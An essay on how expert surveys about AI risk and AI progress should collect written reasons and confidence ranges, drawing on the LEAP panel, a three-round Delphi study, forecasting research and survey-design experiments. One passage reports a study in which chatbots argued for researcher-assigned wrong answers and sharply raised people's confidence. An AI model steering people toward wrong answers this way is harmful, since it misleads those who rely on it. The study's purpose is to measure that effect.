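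The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales. Experts wrote over 460,000 of them, and experts and superforecasters together wrote over 600,000, so the public must have written nearly two-thirds. Readers who see the total could easily overestimate how much expert reasoning the project has collected.

LEAP also collects confidence reports by asking forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates of most quantities. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but gave a 25% chance that the share would be below 9%. Across all the questions where the split could be calculated, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. Asking only for best guesses would have missed about half of this variation.

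The first few results suggest that LEAP's experts are still underestimating AI progress. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, about five years earlier than the median forecast. The benchmark is coarse, however. A reader commented that the score came from 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 14% forecast amounted to about two.

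The testing organisation METR measures how long a software engineering task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. When a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

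In the same survey, LEAP repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from people who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

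Nine months of AI news seem to have brought these groups closer together than four months of argument did in 2022. But the questions were very different, and people may revise a rating of AI's importance more readily than an estimate of the chance of extinction. Since everyone on the LEAP panel writes rationales, we can't separate the effect of writing them from the effect of the news.

### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

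In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute published the answers of 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025). It published the answer of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and LEAP co-author, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

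| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether the result meets the prize's terms, because an outside force acts on OpenAI's fluid. However, the official problem includes a version that allows such a force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

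On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

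None of this settles the LEAP question yet. Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. AI counts as having substantially assisted if five mathematicians in the field would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute will consider a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

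Alpöge published the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of code. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he put it on his own website instead of releasing a conventional paper. The Clay Institute says that checking by computer is not enough because mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The two-year wait may therefore not have started.

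The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", although AI solved the problems in 2026. For the 2030 question to resolve "yes", someone must publish a qualifying account by the end of 2028 and Clay must then act quickly. Clay took about seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which it had awarded the prize when LEAP asked the question.

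This delay, which depends on how fast a journal and a prize committee work, will determine whether Mayland looks like a much better forecaster than the median expert. If Clay recognises one of the proofs by the end of 2030, the median expert's three answers will average a Brier score of 0.27 and Mayland's 0.13. If recognition comes between 2031 and 2040, both will average 0.07.

Even a quick "yes" would be only modest evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the experts' 20% and Mayland's 40% were equally likely to be the right probability for 2030. A "yes" would make 40% twice as likely to be right as 20%, because the event was twice as probable under the 40% forecast. That would still leave a one-in-three chance that the experts' 20% was right and they were unlucky. The result would be stronger evidence when combined with the benchmark questions, where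 the experts also underestimated AI.

The rationales are more informative here than the scores will be. Some people who gave low probabilities doubted that current AI could produce the new concepts such problems require. Others pointed to Clay's two-year rule, which was also Mayland's reason for giving 2% for 2027. An expert who gave 2% because she thought AI incapable of original mathematics will get the same score as Mayland on that question, although events have already shown that her reason was wrong.

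Forecasters who gave high probabilities often relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced the proof about 20 months after the statement, so the statement was a good guide to how close AI was, even though it was about a different company. Mayland said the statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, and he guessed that some of the panel had never seen it.

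### Questions that people read differently

Rationales from the same survey show that forecasters interpreted its questions differently. People who gave high probabilities on the Millennium question tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial assistance, while those who gave low ones tended to apply a stricter test. On a question about sales of "AI-discovered" drugs, people were unsure whether older statistical methods counted as AI, and those with high forecasts mostly interpreted the term broadly.

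LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, as measured from their abstracts. Some people gave low figures because they expected AI to become so common that scientists would no longer mention it. A reader who saw only their numbers would have thought they expected scientists to use AI very little.

The LEAP team had to reword its result on general AI progress. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid, and later corrected it to a forecast that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid description.

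The two can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks that if progress is rapid, 70% of the panel will recognise it, and that if it isn't, 20% will call it rapid anyway. If she gives rapid progress a 6% chance, the share she should expect to choose it is

0.06 × 70% + 0.94 × 20% = 23%

Another expert who expects the panel to be unanimous and right would also answer 23% if he thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. The published average can't be used to tell these experts apart, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has since said he misread the question.

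Critics outside the project noticed the mistake, even though the organisers had more than a million words of rationales to check. The rationales could still help repair the result, because someone who discusses only what AI will be able to do, and never how colleagues might vote, probably answered the simpler question. The LEAP team also dropped a question about students' use of AI because too many people had misinterpreted it.

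### Reasons in a three-round Delphi

Saeri and colleagues asked for reasons in a study that can't be scored in the same way. In September 2025, their 272 experts rated AI risks and could add written reasons. In October and November, they saw charts of the panel's ratings, the comments and an AI-written summary before answering again. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

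The experts seem to have left fairly few comments. Although 125 of them claimed expertise in the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a sample of the last round's feedback on that risk lists 12 comments under "reasoning". The experts who didn't explain themselves may have had different reasons from those who did, and the rest of the panel had no way to know.

Some experts responded to the feedback they read. One changed a rating from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" after agreeing with other people's comments and considering how widely students and teachers now use AI tools. Another read the comments on unreliable AI and kept the same view. A third quoted the AI-written summary to dispute its claim that AI systems have no goals of their own. The researchers selected these excerpts to represent the comments, so the excerpts show that some experts read and used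 the feedback, but not how often it changed a rating.

The paper gives the panel's final ratings but doesn't report how far they moved between rounds. The data are public, so others could work this out. They would need to interpret unchanged ratings carefully, because the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically. This saved time, but it also let someone in a hurry keep an old rating without reconsidering it. About a fifth of the panel didn't complete all three rounds, which could also have shifted the averages.

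By the end of the survey, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies made no further effort to prevent it. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study. Giving reasons over three rounds can't correct for this if most of the panel leans the same way.

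Comments were most useful on the welfare of AI systems, the item that experts had understood in different ways. The instructions had told them to use the severity scale's human rights column, adjusted for AI. One expert thought there was almost certainly no such risk, but added that the suffering could be immense if AI systems turned out to be capable of it. Another thought harm to people was more likely, because they might make bad decisions if they wrongly believed that AI systems had feelings. Averaging the ratings would have hidden that these experts were rating different harms.

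Other comments raised similar problems. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from AI that works less well for some groups, or only the amount that exceeds the harm from whatever people would use without AI. The answer could greatly change the rating. If a biased medical test leads to deaths, but the alternative is a test that many patients can't afford, the first method would count all the deaths and the second might count few or none.

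Before the survey began, the researchers found one fault by having six experts talk through their answers. The experts said the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was too low. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the level below at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The same method could probably have revealed the AI welfare problem, since that problem was in the scale itself.

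### Heavier and lighter demands

Experts do much more work in the cyber-risk studies described earlier. The researchers split an attack into steps and ask how AI changes each one, so a specialist gives about 50 estimates, with a reason for each. If every estimate uses the four-step question, she gives about 200 numbers. If she writes as much per answer as LEAP's experts do, she also writes about 4,600 words.

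When experts estimate each step of a risk scenario and explain their figures, researchers can trace a surprising total back to the step that produced it and read why the expert chose that figure. In a survey that asks only for total losses, they would have to guess. But few people are willing to do this much work, so the panels are small, and one expert who misunderstands a step can noticeably change the result. Most of the estimates also concern things that nobody measures, such as how much an AI assistant raises an attacker's chance of success at one stage, so researchers can't easily check whether the extra detail made the total more accurate.

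By contrast, Katja Grace and colleagues mostly asked for numbers and multiple-choice answers when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although the milestones sound very similar.

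Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random, so they could be confident that the wording made a difference. With thousands of respondents, an organiser can detect that a question is sensitive to its wording without reading any rationales, but a panel of nine specialists is far too small for that. Grace and colleagues still couldn't tell from random assignment why the answers differed. Some respondents may have thought of an occupation as more than a collection of tasks, while others may not have noticed how similar the two questions were.

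## How should an AI risk survey ask for reasons and confidence?

Most AI risk panels are too small to compare question wordings as Grace and colleagues did, so they must ask experts what they meant and why. Nobody has tested requiring such explanations on questions about AI catastrophe, so organisers must rely on studies of other tasks, which vary in relevance.

| Feature of AI risk questions | Closest evidence | Match |
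|---|---|---|
| Answers arrive decades later, if ever | Tournament questions that resolved within about a year | Poor |
| Probabilities are often below 1% | Quiz answers given probabilities of 50% to 100% | Poor |
| Experts see no results to learn from | Tournament forecasters who saw frequent scores | Poor |
| Experts have public positions to defend | People who stated a view and then had to justify it | Good, but those studies didn't measure accuracy |
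| Some answers are uncertain quantities | Epidemiologists and ecologists estimating quantities in their own fields | Good |

The evidence on ranges therefore applies better to AI risk surveys than the evidence on reasons does. Koriat's volunteers were overconfident, but experts who give catastrophes tiny probabilities may not be.

Long delays may also change how people forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, cite earlier research in which forecasters whose feedback was delayed made bolder forecasts that leaned on their theories. Asking such people for supporting reasons gives them another chance to rehearse the theory. The three researchers recommend practice with probabilities below 1% before anyone forecasts extreme risks, and they pair each long-run question with short-run events that bear on it. To choose those events, they calculate

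evidence ratio = (gap between the average long-run forecasts with and without the event) / (typical spread of forecasters' answers in each case)

In their invented example, forecasters give very fast economic growth by 2045 a 45% chance if AI does well on a set of programming problems by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If forecasters' answers typically spread by 14 points in each case, the ratio of the 35-point gap to the spread is 2.5. The forecasters would give very fast growth a 15% chance whoever won a baseball championship, so that question's ratio is zero. An organiser could ask for reasons on the short-run questions with high ratios, because it will soon be clear whether those reasons were good.

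### Is a number without reasons worth having?

Some people who build forecasting tools argue that a bare probability is of little use, especially on AI, because a reader who disagrees with it has nothing to check. They want published forecasts to include the key facts with links to primary sources, the arguments, and ideally a small model whose assumptions a reader can change. They also blame the format of tournaments for producing many shallow guesses, since someone with 40 questions can't spend a day on each.

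Karger and colleagues agree that numbers alone leave people frustrated, and add that a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar concession in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a reply to a 2026 post that called for an end to charitable funding of forecasting. The chief executive writes that forecasts are most useful alongside in-depth reports that set out the main arguments, ideally by several experts who disagree. Most AI topics have no such reports.

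Defenders of bare numbers answer that rationales take a lot of effort to collect and are often unnecessary. People plan around weather forecasts without reading the meteorologist's reasoning, because the forecasts have a good record. Even numbers without a track record show when opinion has shifted and where experts disagree, so an organiser can see where reasons are worth collecting. Decision-makers may also ask for reasons because they distrust the forecasts, and in that case written reasons might not reassure them.

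The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the second argument depends mostly on forecasters having a track record. Weather forecasters have one, and experts on AI benchmarks are acquiring one, though so far they have often underestimated progress. Nobody can have a track record on whether a catastrophe will happen before 2050, so readers of those forecasts do need reasons, but that doesn't mean every expert must write them for every question.

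Reasons can also affect how an organiser should combine the numbers. Suppose two analysts both start at 50% and each moves to 70% after reading one report. If the reports contain independent evidence, the organiser should multiply the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or about 84%

If the analysts read the same report, the answer is still 70%. Their two numbers are the same in both cases, so the organiser can tell which answer is right only by knowing the analysts' sources.

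### Who should write, and when?

| Purpose | Who gives reasons | When |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the expert's own number | Everyone, on a few important items | Before the final number |
| Finding misread questions | A random subset on every item | Straight after the number |
| Informing the next round | Experts with unusual answers or useful facts; optional for others | After the first-round number |
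| Letting readers check the result | A few experts, at length | After the final number |
| Screening out weak answers | Everyone or nobody | After the number |

If a survey aims to make experts reconsider their views, it should require a written rationale, because the experts who would skip an optional one may be those who most need to reconsider. It should also ask for the rationale before experts give their answers, since people tend to defend positions they have already stated.

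Finding misread questions takes far less writing. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have used "random probes", which ask a random sample of respondents to explain their answers. Suppose that 240 experts each rate 24 risks and explain three of their ratings, chosen at random. The organiser gets 30 explanations per risk. If one expert in ten has misread an item, the chance that at least one of the 30 explanations comes from such a person is

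1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

Pilot interviews are worth running first because they can catch common misunderstandings before anyone answers the real survey. Six interviews would probably reveal a mistake that a third of people make, but they would have only a 47% chance of including someone who makes a mistake that 10% of people make. Random probes also have an advantage over the optional comments that Saeri and colleagues collected. Because people choose whether to comment, the organiser can't use those comments to estimate what share of the panel misunderstood.

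Asking respondents to explain their answers can make some of them skip questions or quit. When researchers put the request for an explanation beside the main question on a German salary-comparison website, they lost about 3.7 answers to that question for every useful comment. When they put it on the next page, one extra person quit for every five comments. AI experts may be more patient than visitors to a salary website, but the next page still seems the safer place for the request.

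A survey can also wait until the end to ask experts for explanations. *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* notes that late probes are less likely to influence answers to the survey questions. But Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, found that people probed later needed longer to recall the question and, on one of three probes, were less likely to give an answer that researchers could interpret. People who typed late explanations also drew more on the questions they had answered in between. Immediate probes are therefore better for detecting misreadings. Explaining item 1 may change how an expert answers item 2, but the organiser can limit this by keeping the probes few and random.

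A second round needs facts that other panellists lack, so the request should ask for those directly. Organisers can approach people with unusual answers first, as Delphi organisers often do, but should also invite everyone else to contribute, since an expert near the median may know something important. Karger and colleagues propose judging a rationale by whether it improves its readers' forecasts:

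gain = (old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²

The gain is averaged over everyone who read the rationale. If a reader moves from 40% to 55%, the gain is 0.16 if the event happens and −0.14 if it doesn't. This measure penalises a persuasive writer who leads readers the wrong way, but it only works on questions that resolve.

Outside readers need more detail than most panellists will write. A small test in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that detailed rationales allow an informed reader to check estimates. The researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with their rationales, and he disputed all three. But the test involved only one expert in one field, and he might have rejected the false numbers without seeing any rationales. The project also needed up to a month of part-time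 work from each expert for a single risk model, so an organiser would do better to commission detailed rationales from a few people than to require them from a whole panel.

Screening experts is the weakest reason to require rationales. Scores based on the text are better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones, and an organiser can't compare people fairly if only some of them write. With less work, an organiser could look for rationales that don't match the stated probability and ask those experts which they meant.

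### A questionnaire for one item

The example below asks about cybercrime, which AI may make cheaper and more convincing. The FBI will eventually publish the answer.

1. The FBI publishes the total that Americans report losing to cybercrime each year. The latest total is given here. What total will it publish for 2031? Please answer without discussing it with anyone or consulting a chatbot.
2. What are the lowest and highest totals you find plausible? What is your best guess, meaning the figure that the true total is equally likely to be above or below? How likely is the true total to fall between your lowest and highest figures?
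3. What is the strongest reason to think your best guess is wrong? Would it make the guess too high or too low? Please don't give reasons in its favour.
4. Which past cases are most like this one, and what figure would they suggest for 2031? If nothing is comparable, write "none".
5. Which one source influenced your estimate most? If no source did, write "none".
6. Please give your final lowest figure, highest figure, best guess and chance that the range is right. You are free to change any of them.

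The first step follows usual Delphi practice. It gives the organiser an independent answer and a baseline for measuring change. No experiment described here shows that it improves the final estimate, and experts may defend their first answer. Keeping that answer private and inviting people to change it should reduce this risk, but this is a judgment.

Step 2 has the best support, although the evidence comes from only 58 experts and is more about the range than the best guess. Defining the best guess as a midpoint is a separate choice, meant to get all the experts to give the same kind of estimate.

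The third step is based on Koriat's experiments, in which volunteers chose between two answers. A dollar estimate is different because it can be too high or too low. An expert who thinks only about why losses might be higher may raise her estimate too far. Asking for the direction of the possible error lets the organiser see whether all the experts are worried about the same one.

It is uncertain whether asking for a comparison class helps. Accurate forecasters used comparison classes more often, but teaching people to use them helped little. Asking for one suits cybercrime, which has years of published figures. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks such as AI misalignment and extreme concentration of power have no historical frequencies to anchor estimates. An expert who has to name a comparison for those risks may choose a poor one, so the question accepts "none" as an answer.

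Step 5 is meant to show the organiser whether forty experts relied on forty sources or on one widely read report. Nothing in the tournament data suggests that naming a source makes a forecast more accurate. Allowing "none" here too helps keep experts from feeling obliged to cite something irrelevant.

The last step should present empty boxes instead of the expert's earlier answers, which Saeri's survey displayed. Retyping four numbers takes little effort and shows that the expert looked at them again.

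A question about a one-off event needs some changes. The expert gives a probability at steps 1 and 6 and skips step 2, because nobody can check a range around such a probability. If the probability is tiny, the form should accept answers such as "1 in 5,000", and step 3 should ask for one reason the figure might be too low and one reason it might be too high. Otherwise the objection will nearly always push the estimate upwards. Nobody has tested that version.

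If the six steps take ten minutes per item, 24 items would take an expert four hours. A more realistic survey would give each expert all six steps on three or four items and ask for only numbers on the rest.

### When a chatbot drafts the reasons

Many experts will be tempted to have a chatbot fill in steps 3 to 5. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for signs of this among 250 people paid to answer surveys about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The estimated share who used a language model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on the recruitment website Prolific to over 80% on another, Mechanical Turk. Suspect answers were longer and more detailed. Experts volunteering for a risk survey have different motives from people paid $1.25 to finish quickly, so neither figure can be used to predict what experts will do. But tournament readers rated longer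 rationales higher, and a chatbot can write a long one without any thought from the expert.

It is difficult to detect or prevent AI-written answers. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use, but they had no way to confirm which answers a model had written. Disabling copy and paste made the data worse on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, where AI use was already low, they found no sign of it among the 50 people they had simply asked to avoid AI.

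A complete ban on language models might also reduce accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with a language model to consult. Two groups had an advanced assistant, and the comparison group had a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. Both groups with advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group, even though the researchers had designed one of those assistants to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Leaving out one unusual question raised the gains to 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one.

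The effects on confidence are more worrying, because an expert who talks to a chatbot before giving a range may give one that is too narrow. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots argued for answers the researchers had assigned. On questions that people had been unsure about, their average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards. In the three studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they were also far more confident and far less accurate. Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but those with access to it were still less willing to say "I don't know".

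Shared advice also makes experts' answers more alike. Suppose three experts first estimate a risk at 5%, 10% and 60%, and all ask a chatbot that answers 10%, as the typical model did in Kauk's study. If each moves halfway toward that answer, they end at 7.5%, 10% and 35%. Their average falls from 25% to 17.5% and they appear to agree more, although they have learned only what one chatbot said.

Given these results, a survey might allow chatbots at some steps but not others. Once they have recorded their private estimate, experts can use a chatbot to look up past cases for step 4 or find a document for step 5. They should write the objection themselves in a sentence or two, and state what they used a chatbot for. If a chatbot suggested changing the estimate, they could explain on the form why they accepted or rejected the suggestion.

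A classroom experiment supports that last request. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a data analysis proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. They accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% compared with 81%). Many of the justifications were shallow, so the requirement may have worked partly by slowing students down. The result may not carry over to expert surveys, because the students had a draft to protect and the researchers planted the flaws. Experts may find weak reasoning about AI risk harder to spot.

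### Testing the questionnaire on half the panel

An organiser who is unsure whether steps 3 to 5 are worth the trouble can test them by assigning a random half of the panel to answer all six steps and the other half to answer only steps 1, 2 and 6. Both groups then estimate twice, so any benefit from thinking again is the same for both. The analysis should include everyone assigned to each group.

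A second random assignment can test how reading the reasons affects experts' answers. Before the next round, half of each group sees only the panel's numbers, and the other half also sees the written reasons. The organiser can then compare how much each half improves. To test whether the reasons help with combining answers, she would calculate the panel's forecast with and without using them, and score both.

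The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the number in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

If the requirement improves the average Brier score by 0.02 and individual forecasters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 6.25, or about 100 people in each group. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 would require about 400 in each group.

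That calculation treats every forecaster as a separate piece of evidence, but they all answer the same questions. Suppose each event really has a 70% chance. Experts without the extra steps say 85%, and the extra steps bring them down to 75%. On average their score improves by

0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02

On any single question, though, the more cautious group scores worse by 0.04 if the event occurs and better by 0.16 if it doesn't. With 20 questions, about 14 events should happen, and the average gain is 0.02. If 16 happen, the gain disappears, and if 17 happen, the extra steps appear to do harm. If the questions are independent, 16 or more events will happen about 24% of the time. Recruiting another thousand forecasters wouldn't help, because they would all be scored on the same 20 outcomes.

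In this example, the test would need about 165 questions to reach 80% power, even with an unlimited number of forecasters. A panel that answered eight short-run questions a month would take nearly two years to answer that many. A test with AI questions would probably need more, because one surprise, such as a sudden jump in model capabilities, could determine the answers to many of them at once. A test of 200 experts on 20 questions can show whether the extra steps helped on those 20, but it is much weaker evidence about the next 20.

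The organiser can count skipped items, misread questions and dropouts as soon as the survey closes, but even these measures require large groups. If 20% of people normally drop out and the extra steps raise that to 30%, detecting the difference with the same 80% power takes about 290 people in each group, more than Saeri's whole panel.
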